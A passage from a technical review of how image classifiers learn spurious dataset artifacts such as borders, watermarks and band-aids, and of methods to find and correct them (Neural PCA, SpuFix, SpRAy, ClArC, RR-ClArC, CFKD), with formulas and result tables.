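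Singla and Feizi had earlier reported more spurious features, 630 in 357 classes, but they used a looser standard. They counted any spurious feature, harmful or not, and accepted the majority vote of five annotators. They also examined single neurons, and the top five neurons for a class often respond to much the same pictures. Four of the five did for "groom", yet the annotators labelled three of these spurious and one core. PCA components are orthogonal, so such repetition is rarer. The top five neurons can also miss a spurious feature, as they did with the feeder for "hummingbird".

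Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed their findings on real photographs instead of edited ones. They sorted the 9 million pictures in OpenImages, another collection, by $\alpha_l$ and looked for pictures that contained the feature but not the object, adding some from Flickr when there were too few. In ten photographs of feeders without a hummingbird, component 2 added between 2.9 and 5.9 points to the score, and the network predicted "hummingbird" with 78–94% confidence. Three ordinary ImageNet networks also predicted "hummingbird". Two of the photographs showed bees on the feeder, and the network still predicted "hummingbird" although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

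### Forests and mountain bikes

Singla and Feizi had reported no spurious feature for "mountain bike". Neural PCA found one, but it was forest, not the grey border. All four networks classified some pictures of woodland with no bicycle as "mountain bike".

The border may still be harmful even though it does not appear in this result. Bordered photographs may be too few to dominate one of the ten components, or the distortion-resistant network may be less sensitive to borders than VGG-16 is. The generated pictures also start out grey, so a grey border would hardly show up on them, although the labeller would still have seen it in the training images.

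The two searches overlap little. Neuhaus and colleagues turned 100 of their features into a test set, and only two of its classes, "mountain bike" and "ocarina", are also in the catalogue that Anders and colleagues compiled. For "ocarina", one search found a coloured pattern and the other found people. Most of the 100 features are parts of the scene, such as snow, twigs, water or an athlete, whereas the catalogue consists largely of borders, watermarks and repeated product shots. Neither list is close to complete, so anyone auditing a dataset would benefit from running both methods.

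### Spurious ImageNet and SpuFix

The test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of the 100 features. Two people confirmed that each photograph contained the feature and not the class object, and at least two of four networks had to predict the class. A network's score is the probability that it ranks a real example of the class above one of these photographs, averaged over the 100 classes. A network that does not depend on the spurious features should score 1.

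Neuhaus and colleagues also proposed a correction, SpuFix. It removes the positive contributions of the components marked as spurious, $\mathcal{S}_k$, from the class score:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in \mathcal{S}_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\,0\}.$$

This requires no retraining. To apply it to a different network, they find the direction in that network's last layer that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the class's training images, and cut off its positive part in the same way.

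| Network | Training data | Score | Score with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, distortion-resistant | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Full ImageNet, then the 1,000 classes | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | Full ImageNet, then the 1,000 classes | 0.917 | 0.925 |
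| ViT-L, CLIP | LAION-2B, then the 1,000 classes | 0.912 | 0.914 |

Networks pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, which has roughly 21,000 categories, did better, probably because flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus are separate classes in that collection, so a network has to learn to tell a flag from a flagpole. Despite high average scores, these networks still failed badly on some classes. One network scored 0.93 on "quill" but labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting "quill". This is possible because the score measures only whether real quills get higher probabilities than handwriting, and both can be high. The same network labelled every photograph of ice hockey players without a puck "puck". In the training images the puck is tiny or out of sight, so the network probably never learned what one looks like.

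The researchers chose the photographs partly because two of the four networks used in the selection had misclassified them. This probably makes those four look worse than networks that weren't used in the selection.

SpuFix raised the score of every network in the table, but most by less than 0.02. The network in which the researchers had found the components gained much more, but its accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test fell from 57.4% to 56.8%, partly because some cropped test images of balance beams and pucks show only the surroundings.

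Because the researchers used $\alpha_l$ both to choose the photographs and to build the correction, they also collected ten photographs each of feeders, Venetian-style buildings and US flags without consulting any network. SpuFix reduced the number that the distortion-resistant network labelled "hummingbird" from 6 to 3, "gondola" from 8 to 4 and "flagpole" from 7 to 0. These results suggest that the improvement is real, though thirty photographs is a small sample.

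SpuFix can do little to correct for the forest. In the photographs of woodland, the forest component added only about 0.3 points to the score for "mountain bike", compared with several points for the feeder, so subtracting that contribution would rarely change the network's answer. The network must be recognising the forest largely through other components, which the labeller did not mark.

### Searches that produce descriptions or links

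A newer approach has a model describe images in words. *S²COPE* (2026) applied this to 29,967 skin images from ISIC, in which coloured patches are associated with benign lesions. Without any list of artifacts, its trained concept generator produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "round sticker-like texture". Filtering by these concepts picked out images with patches at a precision of 95.5% and a recall of 83.4%. The researchers used existing patch labels to decide which groups of concepts to filter on, so only the naming was automatic. Pasting patches onto correctly diagnosed malignant lesions changed 74.9% of the diagnoses before they retrained the classifier on the filtered images, and 59.9% afterwards.

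Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for shortcuts in the weights of vision transformers. They train a second model to approximate the transformer's internal computations using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For features $s$ and $t$, they multiply the strength of the link between them by how often both are active:

$$\hat w_{s\to t} = \Pr(a_s>0 \text{ and } a_t>0)\; w_{s\to t}.$$

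This gives a map of links for the whole model instead of one heatmap per image. The proposed way to detect shortcuts automatically is to compare the strength of links with how often the linked features occur together.

To test the map, they neutralised the ten features most strongly linked to each of 50 ImageNet classes. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, and that of a transformer trained with labels fell from 70% to 44%, so the links do identify features that the models use. The test cannot show which links are spurious, because that depends on what the label means. Neutralising "wheel", for example, should also hurt the recognition of mountain bikes, even though wheels are part of the bike.

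### SpRAy on small, unbalanced datasets

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could label every image by whether it had a particular spurious feature, a harder task than pointing out suspicious clusters. Many correction methods need such labels. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images in two classes. In the symmetric version, the feature matched the class in 490 images of each class and didn't match in 10. In the asymmetric version, the feature was evenly split in one class, and only the other class had a minority of 10. A collection of ovarian follicle images kept its natural proportions.

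The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy of SpRAy's labels among the groups it produced:

| Task | Spurious feature | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 82–100% | 98–100% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 20–99% | No usable labels |
| Blond or not | Gender | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Cancer in tissue | Colour cast of the hospital's images | Labels for one class only | 65–100% |
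| Stage of a follicle | Size of the follicle | 63–97% (natural proportions) | – |

SpRAy was reliable only for the brightness of the background, the simplest of these features. It put 30 of the unsmiling faces in the group with a strong watermark, but only 6 (20%) belonged there. The whole class had 10 such images. These labels are poor for correcting a network, but the group is still useful to a person looking for something suspicious, because a fifth of its images have the pattern, compared with only 2% of the whole class.

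Two of the failures would count as successes in an open search. On the tissue images, SpRAy grouped pictures by a black bar that covered part of some of them, instead of by the colour cast. By chance, all the pictures with the bar were of healthy tissue. Delzer and Bender describe the bar as a distraction, which it was for their purpose, but it is also the kind of unnamed artifact that an open search is meant to find. On the "blond" task, SpRAy often grouped faces by the colour of the background.

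Their other difficulties apply to any use of the method. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size, so they drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. The choice of layer mattered more than any other setting. An intermediate layer worked best for background brightness and one of the last two layers for most of the other features, which fits the pattern Anders and colleagues had noticed. Clear heatmaps did not guarantee good clusters, and on the squares some poor-looking heatmaps gave excellent clusters.

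ImageNet is an easier case in some respects. It has far more images per class, and the mountain-bike border is either there or not, whereas every face in the smiling task had a watermark of some opacity. But Delzer and Bender, unlike an ordinary user, knew which feature they were looking for and could keep changing the settings until the clusters matched it. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce their results.

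## Removing reliance by projection and by augmented training

Anders and colleagues propose two ways to stop a network from using an artifact, which they call Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). The augmentative version adds the artifact to images of all classes and continues training, so that the artifact no longer predicts a label. The projective version inserts a fixed calculation between two layers to cancel the artifact's effect on the activations, and requires no further training.

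### Unlearning, deletion and suppression

Anders and colleagues use "unlearning" in its strict sense only for the augmentative version, because that version changes the network's weights. They describe the projective version as suppressing the artifact.

Research on "machine unlearning" usually aims instead to delete the influence of particular training examples. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which someone picks a "forget set" from the training data and seeks a model that keeps its accuracy on the remaining data but shows no influence of the forget set. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data achieves this exactly, but often takes too much computation, so researchers look for approximations that need less. They began with image classifiers.

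Neither version of ClArC meets the standard of machine unlearning, because the bordered photographs still influence the weights. Removing that influence would be the wrong goal for the grey border, since the photographs also show mountain bikes and the network should keep what it learned from those.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns against treating removal and suppression as interchangeable. Removal methods target the training data's effect on a model's parameters, while suppression methods target the trained model's outputs. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "unlearning" for language models, adds that a model can stop giving an answer while the data's influence stays latent, so a differently worded question may bring the answer back. Suppressing an artifact in an image classifier carries a similar risk, because the layers before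 the inserted calculation still represent the border, and any part of that signal the calculation misses can still reach the output.

### The cost of dropping the affected images

The simplest correction is to delete every image with the artifact and train a new network on the rest. Anders and colleagues object that this also discards the useful features in those images, which does the most harm when a class has few images. Deletion would remove about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC and most of the class "jigsaw puzzle". Retraining may also be very expensive.

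Someone also has to find the affected images. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) note in *From Hope to Safety* that cleaning a dataset either shrinks it or takes an impractical amount of labour. The groups that SpRAy proposes help, but Delzer and Bender tested them as labels for every image and found them unreliable.

If most images in a class have the artifact, one could instead discard those without it, so that the artifact no longer varies within the class. This would not help with the border, which would still separate mountain bikes from every other class. Anders and colleagues prefer to change the images so that the artifact is equally common in every class. Adding the artifact is usually easier than removing it, because nobody can recover the pixels under an opaque watermark.

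### Adding the artifact to every class

The augmentative method needs a function $h$ that turns an image without the artifact into one with it. Anders and colleagues choose $h$ so that its outputs lie as close as possible, in average squared distance, to the real examples with the artifact. If $h$ can only add a fixed list of numbers $v$, the best choice is the difference between two averages within the affected class A:

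$$h(x) = x + v, \qquad v = \text{mean}(X_A^+) - \text{mean}(X_A^-),$$

where $X_A^+$ contains the class's examples with the artifact and $X_A^-$ those without it. In their demonstration with points in a plane, an artifact in class A had tilted the dividing line. They added the same shift to some class B points and continued training, and the line returned almost to its position without the artifact.

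The invented example of a border on a quarter of class A images shows why this works. The first training step gave each border pixel a weight proportional to the average of label times pixel value, which was one eighth. If a quarter of class B images also have the border, they contribute minus one eighth, so the average is zero and the step gives the border no weight.

With many classes, the artifact may keep a little of its predictive value. Suppose a data set has 100 equally large classes, and a fifth of the mountain-bike photographs have a border but no other images do. Every bordered image then shows a mountain bike. If the experimenter adds the border to a random half of all images, 60% of the mountain-bike photographs have one, compared with 50% of the others. The probability that a bordered image shows a mountain bike falls from 100% to 1.2%, barely above the 1% for an image picked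 at random.

For artifacts with a fixed position, Anders and colleagues cut the pattern out of an affected photograph by hand and blend it into other images:

$$h(x)_i = a_i x_i + (1-a_i) z_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is the artifact's colour at pixel $i$, and $a_i$ is the share of the original picture that remains visible there. For a mannequin's head, which has no fixed position, they change the activations at a chosen layer with a concept activation vector (CAV). They then freeze the weights up to that layer and train only the later ones, because otherwise the network could change how it represents the head, and the CAV would no longer point to it.

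They first tried the method on the coloured-digit networks, some of which had scored as low as 10% on fully coloured test images. They trained the networks for ten more epochs (passes over the data), with a fifth of the images of every digit now in the colour that had previously marked only one digit. All the networks then scored nearly as well on coloured images as on the ordinary test set.

### Projecting the artifact out

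The projective method uses the formula

$$h(x) = (I - vv^\top)\,x + vv^\top z = x - v\,\big(v \cdot (x - z)\big),$$

where $x$ is an image's activations at one layer, $v$ is a CAV of length 1, $I$ is the identity matrix and $z$ is the mean activation of images in the affected class that lack the artifact. The formula moves every image along $v$ until it is level with the artifact-free ones. Anders and colleagues use the same formula to add an artifact to activations, both in their sensitivity measure and in the augmentative method, except that $z$ is then the mean of images that have the artifact. Delzer and Bender point out that this is why the augmentative method needs more training. Moving every image to the artifact's side makes the unmodified network predict the artifact's class for nearly all of them.

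Consider a layer with only two activations, the first for the core feature and the second for the artifact. An image has $x = (1, 5)$, so it contains the core feature and a strong artifact. The artifact-free mean is $z = (1, 0)$. If the CAV is correct, then $v = (0, 1)$, the distance along it is $v \cdot (x-z) = 5$, and

$$h(x) = (1, 5) - 5\,(0, 1) = (1, 0).$$

The artifact is gone and the core feature is intact. Now suppose the estimated CAV is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which leans towards the core feature. The distance along it is 4, and

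$$h(x) = (1, 5) - 4\,(0.6, 0.8) = (-1.4,\ 1.8).$$

More than a third of the artifact remains, and the core feature has changed sign. If a positive value for the core feature was evidence for the class, its value after the correction is evidence against it.

The wrong CAV also changes images that never had the artifact. The correct CAV leaves an image of another class at $(-1, 0)$ where it is, as it should. Using $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ instead moves the image to $(-0.28, 0.96)$, which removes most of the evidence that it belongs to the other class and adds a false trace of the artifact.

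The method therefore requires every other feature to lie at right angles to $v$, a strong assumption that Anders and colleagues state openly. If the assumption holds, artifact-free images hardly differ from one another along $v$, and the projection leaves them almost unchanged.

A developer could store the projection in the network's existing weights, without adding a layer or doing any training. If the next layer computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x + b$, replacing $x$ with $h(x)$ has the same effect as using the weights $w - (w \cdot v)\,v$ and the constant $b + (w \cdot v)(v \cdot z)$. Unlike unlearning, this gives the network no opportunity to learn to use something else in place of the artifact.

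### ImageNet after augmented training

For each artifact, Anders and colleagues compared a corrected VGG-16 with the uncorrected network from their insertion tests, which had equally long extra training on unmodified images. With the artifact pasted into every validation image, accuracy changed as follows:

| Artifact | Without correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle cuts, "jigsaw puzzle" | Collapses | Returns to about 50% |
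| Central Hanzi watermark, "carton" | Clearly lower | Clear improvement |
| Mannequin head, "stole" | Somewhat lower | Slight improvement |
| Corner watermark, "garbage truck" | Slightly lower | Very slight improvement at best |
| Alibaba watermark, "carton" | Slightly lower | No visible improvement |
| Rounded corners, "stole" | Little change | No visible improvement |

The method helped most where the artifact had reduced accuracy the most. An artifact that hardly affects accuracy leaves little to correct, so the last three rows do not show that the method failed. For the garbage-truck watermark, the heatmaps suggest that the correction had some effect, because the corrected network consistently assigned less relevance to the watermark. But its accuracy barely changed, even when the researchers put the watermark on half of the training images.

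The jigsaw result is the most impressive in the table but the hardest to interpret. The corrected network could name the picture under the puzzle cuts about half the time. If the cuts are a core feature of "jigsaw puzzle", a network that ignores them should also have become worse at recognising puzzles. Accuracy on the unmodified validation images did not visibly decline, but with 100 classes of 50 images each, a network that failed on every jigsaw puzzle would lose only one percentage point overall. Accuracy on the jigsaw class alone would show whether the network had become worse at recognising puzzles.

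The researchers repeated the experiment for the border, the puzzle cuts, the mannequin head and the coloured pattern on "ocarina" pictures, using CAVs at the input and at layers 4 and 10. They mixed the CAV into the activations in equal parts in half of the training examples. When they did the same to all the validation images, the corrected networks were far more accurate than the uncorrected ones and, at the best layer for each artifact, almost as accurate as on unmodified images.

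These scores show only that the networks ignore the CAV, which may not match the artifact, so the heatmaps are also needed. For mountain bikes, relevance moved from the border to the bicycle and its rider, and the affected regions stayed the same throughout the ten epochs, whereas they kept shifting in the comparison network. For the stole, the corrected network removed more relevance from the mannequin's head than the comparison network did, and less from the garment. For the ocarina, the correction did not fully remove the relevance of the coloured pattern. Anders and colleagues suspect that the pattern varied too much, or that their example images did not capture it well enough.

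Heatmaps are more credible evidence for ClArC than for methods that penalise a network's attributions during training. ClArC never trains on the heatmaps, so it does not reward changes to them that leave the network's predictions the same.

The best layer for correction depended on the artifact. For the puzzle cuts it was the input, where a pattern of fixed pixels is easy to describe. For the mannequin head it was layer 10, where the network responds to a head in much the same way wherever it appears in the image.

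### ImageNet after projection

The projective method gave similar results without any training. On unmodified images, it changed the average normalised class scores for "laptop" and "stole" by no more than 0.03. Adding the mannequin-head CAV at layer 4 had raised the average score for "stole" above the correct class's score. The projection brought the scores back close to their original values, at 0.11 for "stole" and 0.87 for the correct class.

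This recovery is less informative than it looks. Because $v$ has length 1, the formula gives

$$h(x + tv) = h(x)$$

for any number $t$. The projection cancels whatever anyone adds along $v$, whether $v$ represents a mannequin's head, the stole or nothing in particular.

The heatmaps of real photographs are again the better evidence. For the laptop lid and the mountain-bike border, the projection was more precise at layer 4 than at layer 10, where it also removed parts of the picture printed on the laptop's lid. For the mannequin heads, bare torsos and coloured ocarina pattern, it worked better at layer 10. For "swimming trunks", the torso lost relevance and the trunks gained some.

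The effect of the projection can depend heavily on the layer. In "stole" pictures, rounded corners always appear with the same blue stole. At layer 4, the projection removed the corners, as intended. At layer 10, it mainly reduced the relevance of the blue stole, the object the class is named after, and the relevance of the corners increased. The heatmaps for the CAV itself did not reveal this problem, because they appeared to highlight the corners at both layers.

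### Band-aids on skin photographs

On ISIC 2019, the researchers tried to stop a VGG-16 from treating colourful band-aids as evidence of a benign mole. When they added the band-aid CAV at layer 10, the projection raised the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.11 to 0.96 and lowered that of the benign class from 0.94 to 0.52, bringing both within 0.01 of their original values.

A result from the input layer confirms that such a recovery is weak evidence. The projection there raised one probability from 0.38 to 0.83 and the other from 0.00 to 0.54, even though the CAV did not represent band-aids and only disrupted the predictions.

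The heatmaps for unaltered photographs with band-aids support the layer 10 correction. The band-aids lost much of their relevance and the moles gained some. Numerical recovery was just as good at layer 4, so the numbers alone gave no reason to prefer either layer, but in the layer 4 heatmaps the moles often lost relevance too.

Anders and colleagues calculated the probabilities on training images because the test set had no labels, and they showed heatmaps for only three photographs. They did not test the danger to patients directly by pasting band-aids next to melanomas.

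### Shirt collars and ears

The correction was least precise on the Adience face photographs, where a VGG-16 with 94.02% accuracy used shirt collars as evidence for "male". The researchers compared photographs of men with and without collars to find the direction for collars.

The CAV also captured uncovered ears, which were often visible in the same pictures. The network's average probability for "male" at layer 10 was originally 0.51. Adding the CAV raised it to 0.94, and the projection then lowered it to 0.40. Anders and colleagues give two possible reasons for the drop below the original value. The network may have relied on collars so heavily that removing them changed its predictions, or the CAV may have included other features of men's faces. The heatmaps favour the second explanation, since the ears lost relevance along with the collars.

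The correction was meant to make the classifier fairer to women who wear collars, but it worked less well on women. In some of their pictures, the collar did not lose relevance, and in one it gained some, while the projection mostly affected the eyes and hairline. In another, the projection removed a pearl necklace that the CAV had treated as a collar, and the network then correctly labelled the woman "female".

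At layer 10, the projection corrected 8.4% of the men the network had mislabelled and 3.1% of the mislabelled women. It also introduced errors for 0.4% of the men and 0.9% of the women the network had labelled correctly. Because the network had labelled most faces correctly, the new errors outnumbered the corrections and overall accuracy fell. If the initial error rate was the same for men and women, these percentages would mean a small gain in accuracy for men, a loss of about 0.7 percentage points for women and an average loss of about 0.3 points.

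Only the men's photographs contained enough collars to estimate a direction, so the researchers had to apply that direction to the women's photographs. Using both classes would not have solved this because, as Delzer and Bender explain, when an artifact goes with a class, a direction estimated across classes also captures the difference between the classes. The same difficulty applies to most class-linked artifacts.

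### Why the estimated direction can be wrong

A CAV can point partly in the direction of the core feature even if the example images differ only in the artifact. This happens because the CAV comes from a linear classifier, and the direction that best separates two groups is not always the direction from one group to the other.

The two-number example can show this. Suppose that adding the artifact raises only the second number, so the true direction is $(0, 1)$. Within each group, the two numbers vary equally and have a correlation of $-0.75$, which means that images with a high first number tend to have a low second one. A classifier can use the first number to cancel part of this variation in the second. If $\Sigma$ is the matrix of variances and covariances within a group, the standard formula for the best separating direction gives

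$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}0.75\\1\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.75\\ -0.75 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This direction reversed the core feature in the projection example. The classifier did its own task perfectly well, but projection requires the direction in which the artifact moves an image.

Dreyer and colleagues measured how large this error is. They added a timestamp to ImageNet photographs, a hidden message to the least significant bits of skin images, and extra brightness to X-rays of hands. They then calculated the true direction by comparing a network's activations with and without the artifact. In VGG-16, the CAVs from linear classifiers and similar methods had a cosine similarity of less than 0.6 with the true direction, where 1 would be a perfect match. A simpler estimate, the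 covariance between each activation and the artifact label, had a similarity above 0.9.

The misestimated CAV in the projection example has a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction, so it is more accurate than these classifiers were. In that example, a CAV that leans more than about 12 degrees towards the core feature (a cosine below 0.98) reverses that feature's sign, because the artifact is five times as strong. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and an error can fall mostly on directions that hardly affect the class, so a low cosine indicates possible harm but does not measure it.

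Dreyer and colleagues also found that heatmaps did not reveal the error, because for all three added artifacts, the heatmaps of poorly aligned CAVs highlighted the artifact about as well as those of the accurate CAV. This weakens the main check that Anders and colleagues used. Heatmaps can still help identify a CAV that responds to ears or to a blue stole, but a heatmap that highlights the artifact does not establish that the CAV points in the right direction.

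The covariance estimate would not have helped with the ears, because it points along the average difference between the two sets of images, and that difference includes ears if men with collars also have more visible ears.

### Features that share a direction

Correcting a network with even an exact CAV can harm it if the core features are not at right angles to the CAV. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption that artifact-free images do not differ along the CAV. In a ResNet-18 trained on ISIC 2019, images without reflections (bright spots of light in the photograph) varied considerably along the CAV for reflections. Images with pale skin or white patches, which may be relevant to a diagnosis, scored especially high.

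They then projected out several artifacts at once and measured accuracy on images that contained none of them. For ISIC, they projected out reflections, band-aids and skin markings. They also used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated images in ten classes, and had added ten kinds of background object to images of one class.

| Network | ISIC, before | ISIC, three artifacts removed | FunnyBirds, before | FunnyBirds, ten artifacts removed |
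|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 93.3% | 3.6% |
| VGG-16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 91.8% | 4.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 86.6% | 10.7% |

On FunnyBirds, the projected networks did no better than guessing. For VGG-16, accuracy fell as the number of removed artifacts grew. Removing a single direction can also lower accuracy. In another FunnyBirds experiment, with two classes, a ResNet-18 had learned to predict one class from a planted green box. The direction for the box overlapped with the features of that class, and projecting it out reduced accuracy on pictures without the box from 98.8% to 40.1%.

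Anders and colleagues saw almost no such damage on ImageNet, but they removed one artifact at a time and used different networks, layers and CAVs. The grey border may also be an easy case, because few objects resemble a grey frame. Together, the two results suggest that users should test the projection on artifact-free images from every class rather than assume it is harmless.

Bareeva and colleagues describe another problem, which better estimates of the direction would not solve. The projection applies to every image, whatever its class, but a feature that is spurious for one class can be a core feature of another. For example, a network may recognise horses partly by the striped hurdles in showjumping pictures. Suppressing the hurdles could also suppress stripes, which the network needs to tell zebras from horses.

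### Accuracy after a correction

A network that stops using an artifact may lose accuracy on an ordinary test set, where the artifact was helping it. For example, a network that recognised some mountain bikes only by their border will now get those wrong. Anders and colleagues note that such a drop is hard to distinguish from one caused by simply confusing the network.

The expected drop can be too small to notice. On the coloured digits, the uncorrected networks scored only about 0.02% better with the artifact in the test data than without it. On ImageNet, a change in one class out of 100 has little effect on the average. For cartons, no drop should occur, because no validation image has the central watermark.

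Testing on images without the artifact would help separate the two explanations. Losing the artifact as a clue should not affect accuracy on these images, so if accuracy falls on them too, the correction has probably damaged core features. By this test, the losses that Bareeva and colleagues measured came from such damage.

Anders and colleagues warn that projection will not improve a network's ability to generalise, since the network's weights never adapt. This warning should be read narrowly, because their method did restore correct answers on images with an added artifact. But projection cannot teach the network anything new about bicycles. If the network fails to recognise a mountain bike in a photograph without a border, projection leaves that image nearly unchanged, and the network will still fail. They see projection's main strength as giving a fairer estimate of how well the network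 performs without help from the artifact.

Training after the projection can remove this limit. Delzer and Bender inserted the projection, then trained the later layers for up to 25 epochs with the earlier ones frozen. They averaged accuracy over the four combinations of class and spurious feature, so images that contradicted the correlation counted as much as the rest. This average rose in all nine settings, but the gains varied widely. When labels for the spurious feature were supplied and the correlation was equally strong in both classes, it rose from 51.1% to 78.6% for squares on a light or dark background, and from 51.3% to 65.9% for smiling faces with a watermark. For blond hair, where the spurious feature was gender, it rose only from 72.7% to 74.4%.

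They also compared layers, and their results only partly support the idea that complex features are best removed in deeper ones. Background brightness, a simple feature, was easiest to remove right after the first convolutional layer. Gender, a more complex feature, was easiest to remove at the fourth or sixth of twelve layers, depending on how it was distributed between the classes, and the deepest layers were among the worst. When gender was unevenly distributed, they used validation images to choose the layer and got the first instead of the sixth, so their correction was worse than the method could have achieved.

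## Other corrections and how they compare

One ClArC method adds an artifact to training examples from every class, and the other cancels it in the activations. Other corrections change the training loss, the training images, the balance between groups of images or the weights of a single layer. Some keep the second method's projection but apply it more selectively or estimate its direction differently.

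### Penalties in the loss

A developer who can mark an artifact's pixels can penalise the network for responding to them. "Right for the Right Reasons", a method from 2017, adds a term to the loss that grows with the slope of the output at the marked pixels. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{p \in M} \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right)^2,$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $M$ is the set of marked pixels and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

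Marking pixels takes a lot of work, and some artifacts have no definite place in the image. Dreyer and colleagues found that the method reduced the relevance of timestamps and shirt collars, but tended to fail when the artifact was extra brightness or a message hidden in the least significant bits, and the network's attention moved to arbitrary features.

Their alternative, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), penalises sensitivity along a CAV. It only needs to know which images contain the artifact, not where. The penalty is

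$$L_{\text{RR}} = \Big(\nabla_a\big[m \cdot \tilde f(a)\big] \cdot v\Big)^2,$$

where $a$ is the activations at one layer, $\tilde f$ is the part of the network after that layer, $v$ is the CAV and $m$ contains one number per class. For a single class, this is the square of the sensitivity that Kim and colleagues measure with CAVs. As in augmentative ClArC, the layers up to $a$ stay frozen.

The list $m$ can limit a correction to one class, which projection can't do. If $m$ has a 1 for "horse" and 0 elsewhere, the network learns to ignore striped hurdles when scoring horses but can still use stripes to recognise zebras.

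A developer could try to correct every class by setting all the numbers to 1, but then opposite sensitivities cancel. If adding the artifact raises one class's score at a rate of 3 and lowers another's at the same rate, the penalty is zero. Dreyer and colleagues got better results by choosing each number at random from −1 and 1 for every image, so that opposite sensitivities no longer cancel on average. In this example, the penalty would be 0 half the time and 36 the other half, and the average, 18, is the sum of the two squared sensitivities.

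The penalty is also limited, because it covers only a tiny step along $v$. Adding a band-aid to a photograph moves the activations a long way, and a ReLU network's output can be flat at the starting point but steep further on. The corrected model therefore still needs an insertion test.

### Refinements of the projection

Bareeva and colleagues had shown that projection can badly damage accuracy on artifact-free images, so they proposed applying it only under certain conditions. Their method, reactive ClArC, can check which class the network predicts and apply the projection only if the artifact is linked to that class. It then doesn't remove the stripes from a zebra that the network labels "zebra", but still corrects a bordered teapot that the network labels "mountain bike".

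Pattern CAVs change how the direction is estimated. If $q$ is 1 for images with the artifact and 0 for the others, the pattern CAV is

$$v = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, q)}{\operatorname{var}(q)}.$$

Because $q$ has only two values, this equals the mean activation of images with the artifact minus the mean of those without it. Anders and colleagues use the same difference as the shift in their augmentative method. It differs only in length from the covariance estimate, which matched the true direction much better than linear classifiers did.

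Delzer and Bender found that pattern CAVs usually gave better corrections too. On the images of ovarian follicles, their tuning procedure chose a linear classifier's CAV, and the corrected network's accuracy averaged 76.6% over the groups. A pattern CAV with otherwise identical settings would have given 81.1%.

### Generating the missing images

A dataset in which only mountain bikes have grey borders lacks pictures of other things with borders. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates such missing examples without anyone having to name the artifact. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe a procedure with four steps:

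1. A generative model alters each image just enough for the classifier to change its answer. The result is called a counterfactual.
2. A teacher who knows the task compares the two images and decides whether the true class has changed.
3. If it has not, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.
4. The classifier trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle can start again.

Suppose a classifier has learned to associate a bold watermark with smiling. To change its prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling", the generative model may darken the watermark and leave the mouth unchanged. The teacher still labels the face "not smiling", so the training set gains an unsmiling face with a bold watermark.

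CFKD can work even if the original data contain no such image. However, it was developed for tasks with few classes. Each counterfactual covers a change from one class to one other, so covering the 1,000 classes of ImageNet could take an impractical number of images.

It also depends heavily on the generator. One test used small squares on a background whose brightness correlated with the label. Accuracy averaged over the four groups rose from 51.1% to 94.5% with the generator that Bender and colleagues recommend, but did not change with two of the three alternatives. On tissue images, none of the three alternatives helped. The teacher matters too, as the classifier's accuracy fell to chance when the teacher accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random.

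### Taking the artifact out of the images

Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, remove the artifact from the training images and then retrain. They describe each image $x$ as a weighted sum of patterns $d_j$ from a large dictionary, choosing the weights $\alpha_j$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\|\sum_j \alpha_j d_j - x\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\alpha_j|.$$

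The second term sets most weights to zero, so each image uses only a few patterns. An attribution method then assigns the classifier's score to these patterns instead of to pixels. Removing a pattern subtracts its contribution $\alpha_j d_j$ from the image. This can erase a line drawn across a digit and leave the digit's strokes mostly intact, whereas greying out the line's pixels would also remove the parts of the strokes that it crosses.

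The experiment used handwritten digits, with one of three marks on every training image of a "6": a horizontal stripe, a dotted line or a small signature. In the test images, the marks were spread evenly over all the digits. After the cleaning, retrained networks came within 0.7, 0.0 and 0.2 percentage points of networks trained on unmarked data. The best results came from removing between 1.0% and 5.8% of the dictionary.

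These results are best cases, because Schnake and colleagues supplied a mask showing where the mark was, and the reported scores are the highest across many removal amounts. Digits are also much easier to build from a dictionary than photographs of bicycles are. Still, unlike changing a network, cleaning the data also keeps the shortcut out of any network later trained on the cleaned images.

### Balancing the groups

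Two widely used corrections rely on group labels, which record both an image's class and whether it contains the artifact. With two classes and one artifact, there are four groups.

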